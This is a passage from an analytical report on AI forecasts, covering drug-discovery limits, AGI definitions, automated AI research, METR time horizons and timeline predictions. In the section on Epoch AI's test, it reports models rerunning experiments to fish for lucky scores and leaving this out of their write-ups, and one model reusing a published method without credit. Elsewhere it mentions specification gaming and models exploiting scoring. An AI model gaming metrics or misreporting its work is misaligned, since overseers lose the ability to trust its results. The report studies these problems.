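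A laboratory test is slower and less reliable. Suppose five of 5,000 molecules would work as drugs, and the test passes all five but also 1% of the others. The company then has about 55 candidates, 50 of them useless, and may need years of trials to find the five that work. Better AI helps here mainly by making the first test more accurate, which requires good data that somebody has to produce in a laboratory.

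Experiments also take time that computing power can't remove. Human cells in a dish need about a day to divide, and a side effect that appears after two years of treatment takes two years to observe. Laboratories can run more experiments at once, but each one still takes as long. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI and expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. By that standard, mathematics is unusually easy for AI and medicine is unusually hard.

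### One drug from start to finish

The table follows a hypothetical drug that succeeds at every stage. The trial lengths fall within the FDA's usual ranges, and the other figures are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Stage | Ordinary discovery | Discovery four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target and design a molecule | 4 years | 1 year |
| Test safety in the laboratory and in animals | 1 year | 1 year |
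| Phase 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Phase 2 | 1 year 6 months | 1 year 6 months |
| Phase 3 | 3 years | 3 years |
| FDA review | 1 year | 1 year |
| Total | 11 years | 8 years |

Making discovery four times as fast shortens the whole process by 27%. Even if discovery took no time, the drug would still take seven years, a reduction of 36%.

Those seven years are a problem for Amodei's forecast. At this pace, a cure would have to be ready for safety tests by September 2029 to be finished by September 2036, ten years from September 2026. To meet the five-year end of his range, it would have had to be ready in September 2024. For even the ten-year forecast to hold, companies would have to find most of the cures in the next three years, or trials would have to become much shorter.

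Amodei anticipated this objection in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. The statistics partly support him, since the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, and a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine went from its first volunteers to emergency authorisation in under eight months in 2020, partly because it worked so well.

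Covid was spreading fast, so researchers running vaccine trials learned within months who was protected. Alzheimer's disease develops over years, so researchers testing a drug to prevent it have to wait much longer to see who falls ill. They could save time by measuring an early sign of the disease, such as a protein in the blood. But regulators would first need evidence that changing this sign prevents the illness, and gathering that evidence also takes long trials.

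AI could do more by choosing better drug candidates than by finding them sooner. If half of drugs passed phase 2 instead of a third, nine or ten of every 100 candidates would get through all three phases, instead of six or seven. Faster discovery also lets a company test more candidates. A team that went from one candidate a year to four could expect a success about every four years instead of every 15. But it would have to run four times as many trials, which usually cost far more than discovery.

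### Who pays for discoveries?

Hardly anyone pays for a mathematical proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). At its third-quarter rate of $17.0 billion, Anthropic earns that much in about eight minutes. Marcus asked why such an astonishing proof wasn't "immediately rescuing the market", and one answer is that it gives companies nothing new to sell. Hurricane forecasts are worth far more to the public than a proof, but people usually get them free from government agencies.

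Drug companies pay for discovery, but mostly when it succeeds. In 2024 Isomorphic signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth up to about $3 billion, but the two companies paid only $82.5 million of that upfront. Anthropic takes in that much in about half a day. Isomorphic has also raised a total of $7.7 billion from investors, which is about 1% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026.

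Selling AI to researchers would not change the comparison much. The world's drug companies spend roughly $300 billion a year on research. If they spent 5% of that on AI, AI companies would receive $15 billion a year. Anthropic earned more than that in one quarter, mostly from businesses.

A company that owns a successful drug can earn much more. The cancer drug Keytruda brought in nearly $30 billion in 2024, and Takeda paid $4 billion upfront for zasocitinib before the drug had finished its trials. To earn that much, an AI company would have to own drugs itself, as Isomorphic plans to, and pay for the trials of the many that fail. The income would also arrive late. A molecule that Isomorphic designs in 2027 might reach patients around 2034, when most of the servers that companies bought in 2026 will be past their six-year lives.

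## What do the companies mean by AGI, and how close are they?

The best models of late 2026 qualify as AGI under some definitions and fall short under others. OpenAI and Anthropic have turned to a narrower target, an AI that does AI research. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were finishing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them. But in an Epoch AI test that month, models could not invent a training method as good as one people had recently published.

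### Jobs, percentiles and human minds

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system must do better than people, not just match them, and work without close supervision. Read literally, the definition also covers physical work such as plumbing and nursing.

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale that rates AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of non-physical tasks they cover. An "emerging" AGI does about as well as an unskilled person, or slightly better. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A system that outperforms everyone is a superintelligence. The paper placed the ChatGPT of that year at the emerging level.

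Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and a large group of co-authors started instead from psychologists' theories of human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI*, their October 2025 paper, defines AGI as an AI with the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides the total score equally among ten abilities, including mathematics, reading and writing, visual processing and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories, which people do whenever they learn from experience.

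François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, has suggested a more practical sign. He thinks AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

### Puzzles without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few coloured grids that change according to an unstated rule, then applies the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small video games with no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and how to win, and is scored on how many actions it takes compared with people.

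When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve all its games and the best models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% using a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, a result ARC Prize verified. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, where Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79%. Astra also scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3 had scored 3% on that test in May 2025.

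The set-up matters because it controls what information a model keeps as it works. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the standard software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed its older actions too. When testers let the model keep its reasoning and condensed its older steps instead of deleting them, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and it produced a sixth as much text. A person playing a game doesn't forget her plan after every move, so the adapted set-up is probably the better measure of what a model can do, although the standard one is fairer for comparing companies.

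A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 isn't enough to count as AGI by Chollet's criterion, since somebody may design a fourth version that is easy for people but hard for models. But AI took about five years to beat the first version, from 2019, and only eight months to beat the third.

### One generation of models, several verdicts

| Definition | Do late-2026 models qualify? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
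| OpenAI's charter | No | Fable 5.2 matched professionals on 41.3% of freelance projects; the charter requires beating them at most work |
| DeepMind's "competent" level | Borderline | Above the median professional on some kinds of office work, slightly below on others |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | Probably not | Weak at learning from experience |
| DeepMind's superintelligence | No | Ahead of nearly everyone in parts of mathematics, but not across most tasks |
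| Chollet's sign | Unsettled | Depends on whether people can still find easy tasks that defeat AI |

The "competent" verdict is based on how often a system matches or beats a randomly chosen professional, which a system as good as the median professional should do about half the time. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks, GPT-5.4 did so in 83% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, which has more design and video work, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, a little under half. A buyer could reasonably call these models competent at writing reports but not yet at animation.

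Under the Hendrycks definition, a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still not be AGI if it couldn't store new memories. A model's parameters are fixed after training, so it normally learns nothing lasting from last week's work unless software saves notes for it to reread. Hendrycks and his co-authors count such notes as a workaround. A model with full marks for the other nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90%.

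The companies use the word more loosely. Altman and Pachocki seem to use it for both a product (a "personal AGI" for everyone) and a historical era (a "post-AGI world"). Altman said in 2025 that AGI was not a very useful term. Amodei prefers "powerful AI", meaning something close to his "country of geniuses". Hassabis uses AGI more strictly, for a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have.

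The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed by contract to treat AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Their October 2025 agreement instead required an independent panel to verify any claim by OpenAI to have achieved AGI. Because the term has so many definitions, a company could announce AGI without having built anything new.

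### Why AI research comes first

An automated AI researcher is easier to define than AGI, and it could help with every other goal. Better training methods could make search answers cheaper to produce, reduce the errors that cause long tasks to fail, and improve the models that predict which molecules will work as drugs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also argues that automated research could help people defend themselves against increasingly capable AI.

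AI research is also better suited to automation than most science. The experiments are computer programs that run on chips the lab already controls, and many produce a score within hours or days, while a drug trial can take years. The lab can also try each new model on its own researchers' work before any customer uses it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes an early example, in which Sol worked from a fairly vague prompt. Post-training turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Even so, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI judged that no model in that family reached its "High" threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework set that threshold at roughly the benefit of giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant.

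### From intern to researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI first announced plans for an AI with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and, by March 2028, a "fully autonomous" researcher that could run its own projects, according to The Decoder. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

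OpenAI did not say how often an intern must succeed, so a few successes at multi-day tasks would satisfy the definition. The longest tasks it reported results for take a person four to eight hours, and people stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successes on those tasks. Human interns also need help, and OpenAI may have had this in mind.

The March 2028 goal has become easier to meet, though the date has not changed. Altman and Pachocki's hedged version of June 2026 requires only that the system do a significant fraction of the research, and in September the company described a researcher that works under human supervision. A supervised system that does much of the research would now meet the goal.

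OpenAI's staff have changed how they work. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October the median was $2,400, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Some of the increase came from a switch to more expensive models. Spending on agents also measures activity, including time spent on bad ideas.

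### Anthropic and "closing the loop"

The loop in Anthropic's phrase is a model helping with research that produces a better model, and it can close gradually. Full recursive self-improvement means that an AI designs its successor without human help, and Anthropic said in June that nobody had achieved this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" because researchers are still unsure how to align AI.

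Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making the loop the core of Anthropic's business. One clue to how far the loop has closed is the prospectus's statement that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold requires that AI capabilities be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that automation be a plausible cause.

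Ajeya Cotra, who works at the non-profit evaluator METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came close to that view about models from as early as July. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had passed the company's early-warning threshold.

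### Four measurements

| Measurement | Work covered | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Tasks of two to four human hours that staff gave to agents | The agent finishes without help | 46%, up from 23% in March |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Its AI research and development, weighted by human working time | Claude does most of a task from a broad prompt, under supervision | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
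| Epoch AI, October 2026 | One research project from idea to result | Improvement compared with a recent human invention | 15% of the human method's gain, at best |
| METR, August to October 2026 | Anthropic's models on clearly defined tasks | Speed of improvement | 1.9 times the earlier rate (range: 1.5 to 2.8) |

OpenAI's figure comes from real work, which makes it more relevant than an exam, but researchers choose what to delegate. They may have learned to pick tasks that agents do well, so the rise from 23% to 46% may reflect better task selection as well as better models. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

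Anthropic's index relies partly on Claude's own ratings, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If Claude overrates its contribution, the result will be too high, though a constant bias could hardly explain a jump from under 1% to 26% in six months.

Epoch AI's test is the hardest of the four because the agent has to supply the idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. The comparison was SDPO, a method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

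Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after correcting for slower training and for parts of the gain that broke the rules. Fable 5 found nothing useful. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left its own out.

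The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still fell short of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO without crediting it. So the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out. But this was one project with a handful of models, which might have done better with another invention.

The test by CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project, had a similar outcome. Agents wrote papers on questions that human researchers had already studied, and those researchers rejected the agents' papers. Models do better when the goal is to improve a single number. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to shorten the time needed to train a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy on one chip. Claude Fable 5 did best, and was also the best at exploiting loopholes in the rules.

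METR had the best access. Its team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Its estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 times the earlier rate when it includes other labs' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence the team found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot check part of the conclusion.

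### Why the results don't conflict

Errors compound over a research project. An agent with a 46% chance of completing each task would finish five in a row only 2% of the time. It can still save a researcher many hours if the researcher steps in after each failure. OpenAI's measure includes those savings, while Epoch AI's test measures only what the agent achieves alone.

The 46% and 26% figures also measure different things. If researchers delegate 60% of their work, by time, and agents complete 46% of the delegated work unaided, the agents do about 28% of all the work. The two figures come from different companies, so this example shows only that they are compatible.

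OpenAI's researchers describe the same division of labour. They complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", and said the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra had come from people. But they credited Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with helping to generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI's main results come from older models, and some of the gap in ideas may have closed since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which makes any such change harder to detect.

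### How a doubling could compound

If AI speeds up AI research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research further. Cotra argues that METR's result implies that AI speeds up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve because labs use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total to four requires three units from better methods, so researchers would have to find them three times as fast.

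Discoveries in turn need both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes, for simplicity, that the two matter equally:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, doubling output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, which raises the labour required. Cotra settles on roughly ten but calls the number very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12.

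Anthropic's index gives some reason to doubt a tenfold speedup. If Claude took over 26% of the work without using any human time, people would need 74% as long to finish the rest, a speedup of only 1.35. To reach ten, they would also have to do that remaining work more than seven times as fast. This is possible, since Claude helps with tasks that people lead and its share may have grown after August. But METR's lower estimate of 1.4 fits the index more easily. By Cotra's method, without the allowance for harder ideas, that estimate implies a labour speedup of a little over three.

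Using AI to improve AI accelerates progress only if each new model speeds up research by more than the next improvement adds to the work. If each model makes research 50% faster, progress accelerates when the next improvement takes 40% more work, but slows when it takes 60% more, even though the tools keep improving. Cotra says a naive extrapolation of the current trend leads to superintelligence within a year, far sooner than most outside forecasts.

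People who follow the subject closely have underestimated the speedup before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Progress also appears to be accelerating outside Anthropic. METR calculated from data OpenAI published in November that the company's base models had improved at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

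### Chips and waiting time

The main objection is that a lab can copy its AI researchers but not its chips. Under Cotra's formula, a hundred times as much labour with the same compute yields only ten times the output, and even that may overstate the gain. If every idea needs a large training run to test it, extra researchers will just have to wait for compute.

Waiting for experiments also limits progress. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days of thinking and programming, followed by ten days of running the experiment. Researchers who worked ten times as fast would shorten the cycle from 20 days to 11, and even infinitely fast ones could not get it below ten. Experiments that take weeks to produce results at full scale would limit an automated lab much as clinical trials limit drug companies.

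OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. Its researchers seem to agree. In a survey, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents, but only 30% of its compute. In August, after new security rules restricted work on Astra, the computing power devoted to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in a week, but teams made up about 85% of the drop by running other models' experiments on the freed chips.

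Labs have ways around both limits. Researchers can test ideas on small models first, run many experiments at once, and use AI to write code that gets more out of each chip. A system with better judgement would also waste fewer runs. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so sceptics can't check the part of the report most relevant to their objection.

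Scarce compute would slow an automated researcher, but it would also give a lab a stronger reason to buy chips. In Cotra's formula, ten times as much research labour makes each additional unit of experiment compute about 3.2 times as productive. A lab that expects its agents to do most of its research therefore has a use for more data centres, if somebody will pay for them, even without more demand from customers.

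## Do the companies' dates agree with independent forecasts?

The companies' dates for AI that does AI research fall within the range of independent forecasts. OpenAI is aiming for March 2028, while the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects a more capable system in 2027. Forecasters disagree far more about when AI will transform the economy, and some expect that to take decades. Executives have often named dates that were too early, but both OpenAI and outside forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

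### Turning a promise into a date

Forecasters can't predict when "personal superintelligence" will arrive until someone defines what would count as achieving it. They have to choose something measurable, decide what level is enough, extend the trend to that level, and allow time for people to start using the result.

For office work, the threshold could be a score of 80% on the Remote Labor Index. The best score rose from 15.8% in July 2026 to 41.3% in November. It makes more sense to extrapolate the odds of success than the scores themselves, because a straight line through the scores would eventually pass 100%. The odds rose from 0.19 to 0.70, a 3.75-fold increase in about four months, and a score of 80% corresponds to odds of 4. AI would reach that score in about five more months at the same pace, or in ten to eleven months at half the pace, which means between April and September 2027.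 Two scores are weak evidence of a trend, however.

| Purpose | Measure and threshold | Trend extended to the threshold | Time to deploy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Advertising earns $8 a year per weekly ChatGPT user, the estimated inference cost in 2025 | August 2027, if revenue doubles every six months from $3 | None; the product is on sale | Cost |
| Office work | 80% on the Remote Labor Index | April to September 2027 | A year or more, while firms reorganise | Trust |
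| Everything assistant | 95% of 50-step errands finished without help | Early 2029, if a 2% error rate per step halves every six months | Depends on shops admitting agents | Trust and law |
| Companions | 15% of adults use AI daily for company or emotional support | About 2030, according to an expert panel | None | Law |
| Science | The FDA approves a drug that AI clearly designed | About 2031, for a drug that starts phase 3 in 2027 | A year or two | Experiment |
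| AGI | A time horizon of one working month | June 2027 to April 2028 | Months inside a lab, years outside | Capability |

Only the rows for office work and AGI extend a measured trend in what AI can do. The growth rates for search and assistants are assumptions, and different assumptions would move those dates by a year or more. Any system that deserves to be called AGI should reach a working-month horizon, at least in software, but a system could reach it without being AGI.

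### METR's time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR times professionals on each task, runs the model on it six times, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

P(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^k)

Here P is the chance of success, T is the time the task takes a human, H is the horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, the chance is 50%.

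A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do everything a professional can do in two hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR timed were new to each project, as a freelancer would be, and that most tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

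Horizons have grown roughly exponentially:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

The time t needed to reach a target horizon H is t = d × log2(H/H0), where H0 is the starting horizon and d is the doubling time. A working month is about 167 hours, so going from a 16-hour horizon to a one-month horizon takes log2(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. That is about 14 months if the doubling time is four months and about 24 months if it is seven.

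The newsletter *Understanding AI* lists the horizons of successive models as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The doubling time has shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts it at around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR estimates about 129 days for the period since 2023, with a range of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

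If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 129 days from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it will reach a working month in June 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it will do so in April 2028. OpenAI's target of March 2028 is near the later date, so OpenAI could meet it without progress speeding up, but only if success on software tasks carries over to research.

### Which objections would move the date?

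METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because it has too few tasks that long. METR (2026) had already increased its tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, out of 228 in total. Metavert adds that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours as illegitimate, for instance because the model had exploited the scoring.

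Earlier parts of the trend have similar problems. *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 was mostly in the one-to-four-hour range, where METR's suite then had just 14 tasks. When METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its statistical model, some recent horizons fell by up to 20%.

Errors in METR's time horizons matter less than their size suggests. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent pace.

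A more important question is whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the gain from GPT-4 to o1 fell in that easier range. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises at a nearly regular rate with task length, so this objection undermines the early trend more than the recent one.

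The recent trend could still slow. Much of the acceleration since 2024 may have come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Labs used little compute for it at first, so they could increase the amount quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of all training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total.

The most damaging objection is that METR's tasks are neater than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on September 1, the benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

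Requiring 80% success exaggerates the gap somewhat. If 15% of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible as described, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks, which suggests a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Extending METR's trend from February to October 2026 gives a 50% horizon of about 46 hours, still around 20 times as long.

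If that ratio stayed constant, agents would be able to complete real research tasks that take a person a working month around the end of 2028, about a year and a half later than on METR's tasks. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would make the date later still. But OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate and may hand over harder work as agents improve, so the agents' ability could be growing faster than their success rate suggests.

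METR tried to measure the messier work in its November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially at some tasks but were weaker at work that needed judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, though the model was a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers.

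Cost is another limit. The Decoder reported that METR proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. A model could therefore have a month-long time horizon and still cost more than the researcher it was meant to replace. METR (2026) also cautions that agents may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve the highly tuned methods that frontier labs use.

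Trend forecasts can also underestimate the pace of progress. Researchers using data up to April 2026 predicted that models answering without written reasoning might pass a seven-minute time horizon by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra's horizon was already roughly 15 to 40 minutes in 2026.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

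Epoch AI's index puts models on a single scale even if they took different tests. It combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The statistical model gives each AI an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

An AI that scores 60% on a hard benchmark gets a higher ability score than one that scores 60% on an easy benchmark. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

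Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. At 14 points a year from GPT-5's score in August 2025, the best score would have been about 167 or 168, so Fable 5.2 arrived about half a year early. Hong found that both models still fell short of Epoch AI's own employee standard.

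A point on the index doesn't stand for a fixed amount of ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares it to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same size as the step from 115 to 130. The index could therefore show a straight line during a real acceleration, or show an acceleration that didn't happen. He also warns that the index and METR's horizons may share flaws because developers train models partly to do well on benchmarks, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks.

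Epoch AI found that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. On the fourth, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, progress fitted a single steady trend. Labs had not focused their reinforcement learning on that set-up, which may be why progress there didn't speed up.

### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures a model before reinforcement learning. The model reads text it has not seen and assigns a probability p to each next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A perplexity of four means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's measurements and proposed the metric as a basis for shared safety standards.

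*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability its models assigned to the correct token rose about 2% a year before then and about 17% a year afterwards.

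Extending the new line far into the future would be a mistake. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released the accumulated improvements at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If so, the steep fall is a one-time catch-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the earlier part of the chart. The philosopher Toby Ord fears that the whole pattern is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but the sample of test text was small.

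Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but scored 127 and 149 on capability. At 14 points a year, that difference is more than a year and a half of progress, and most of it came from training that the loss doesn't measure. Kaplan makes the same objection to using loss as the basis for a limit. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that even when their loss stayed the same, downloadable models improved on the index 52% as fast as the best downloadable models did.

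The index has not shown a break like the one in OpenAI's loss. To explain this difference, METR hypothesized in a December note that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until somebody tests this, the loss data are better evidence that pretraining has resumed than that AGI is seven times closer.

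### What each forecast is about

Forecasts often seem to disagree because they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | AI may do a significant fraction of its research | March 2028 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | Within one to two years |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, by April 2025 | AGI, variously defined | Within five years |
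| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A lab would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Thomas Kwa of METR, February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research | About 2032 |
| Metaculus users, late 2025 | One system passes a set of tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car | Early 2030s |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, late 2025 | "Rapid" progress, with AI doing years of research in days or weeks | About 23% by 2030 |
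| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | AI transforms the economy | Decades |

The row for the three company heads comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI.

The group has changed its forecasts several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI system so capable that a lab would rather dismiss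 its software engineers than stop using AI for software.

Part of that change came from his own assumptions. He cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one. With a four-month doubling time, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group conceded that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. If AI makes them 1.5 times as fast and the gain above 1 doubles every six months, the gain would grow from 0.5 to 4 in 18 months, making engineers five times as fast.

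In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their date for a "superhuman AI researcher" to 2027 after METR's study of Anthropic. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had given even odds of one before 2029. The group calculates that the acceleration METR attributed to AI is five months ahead of their 2027 scenario. Their new date is therefore no more reliable than METR's assessment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that assessment.

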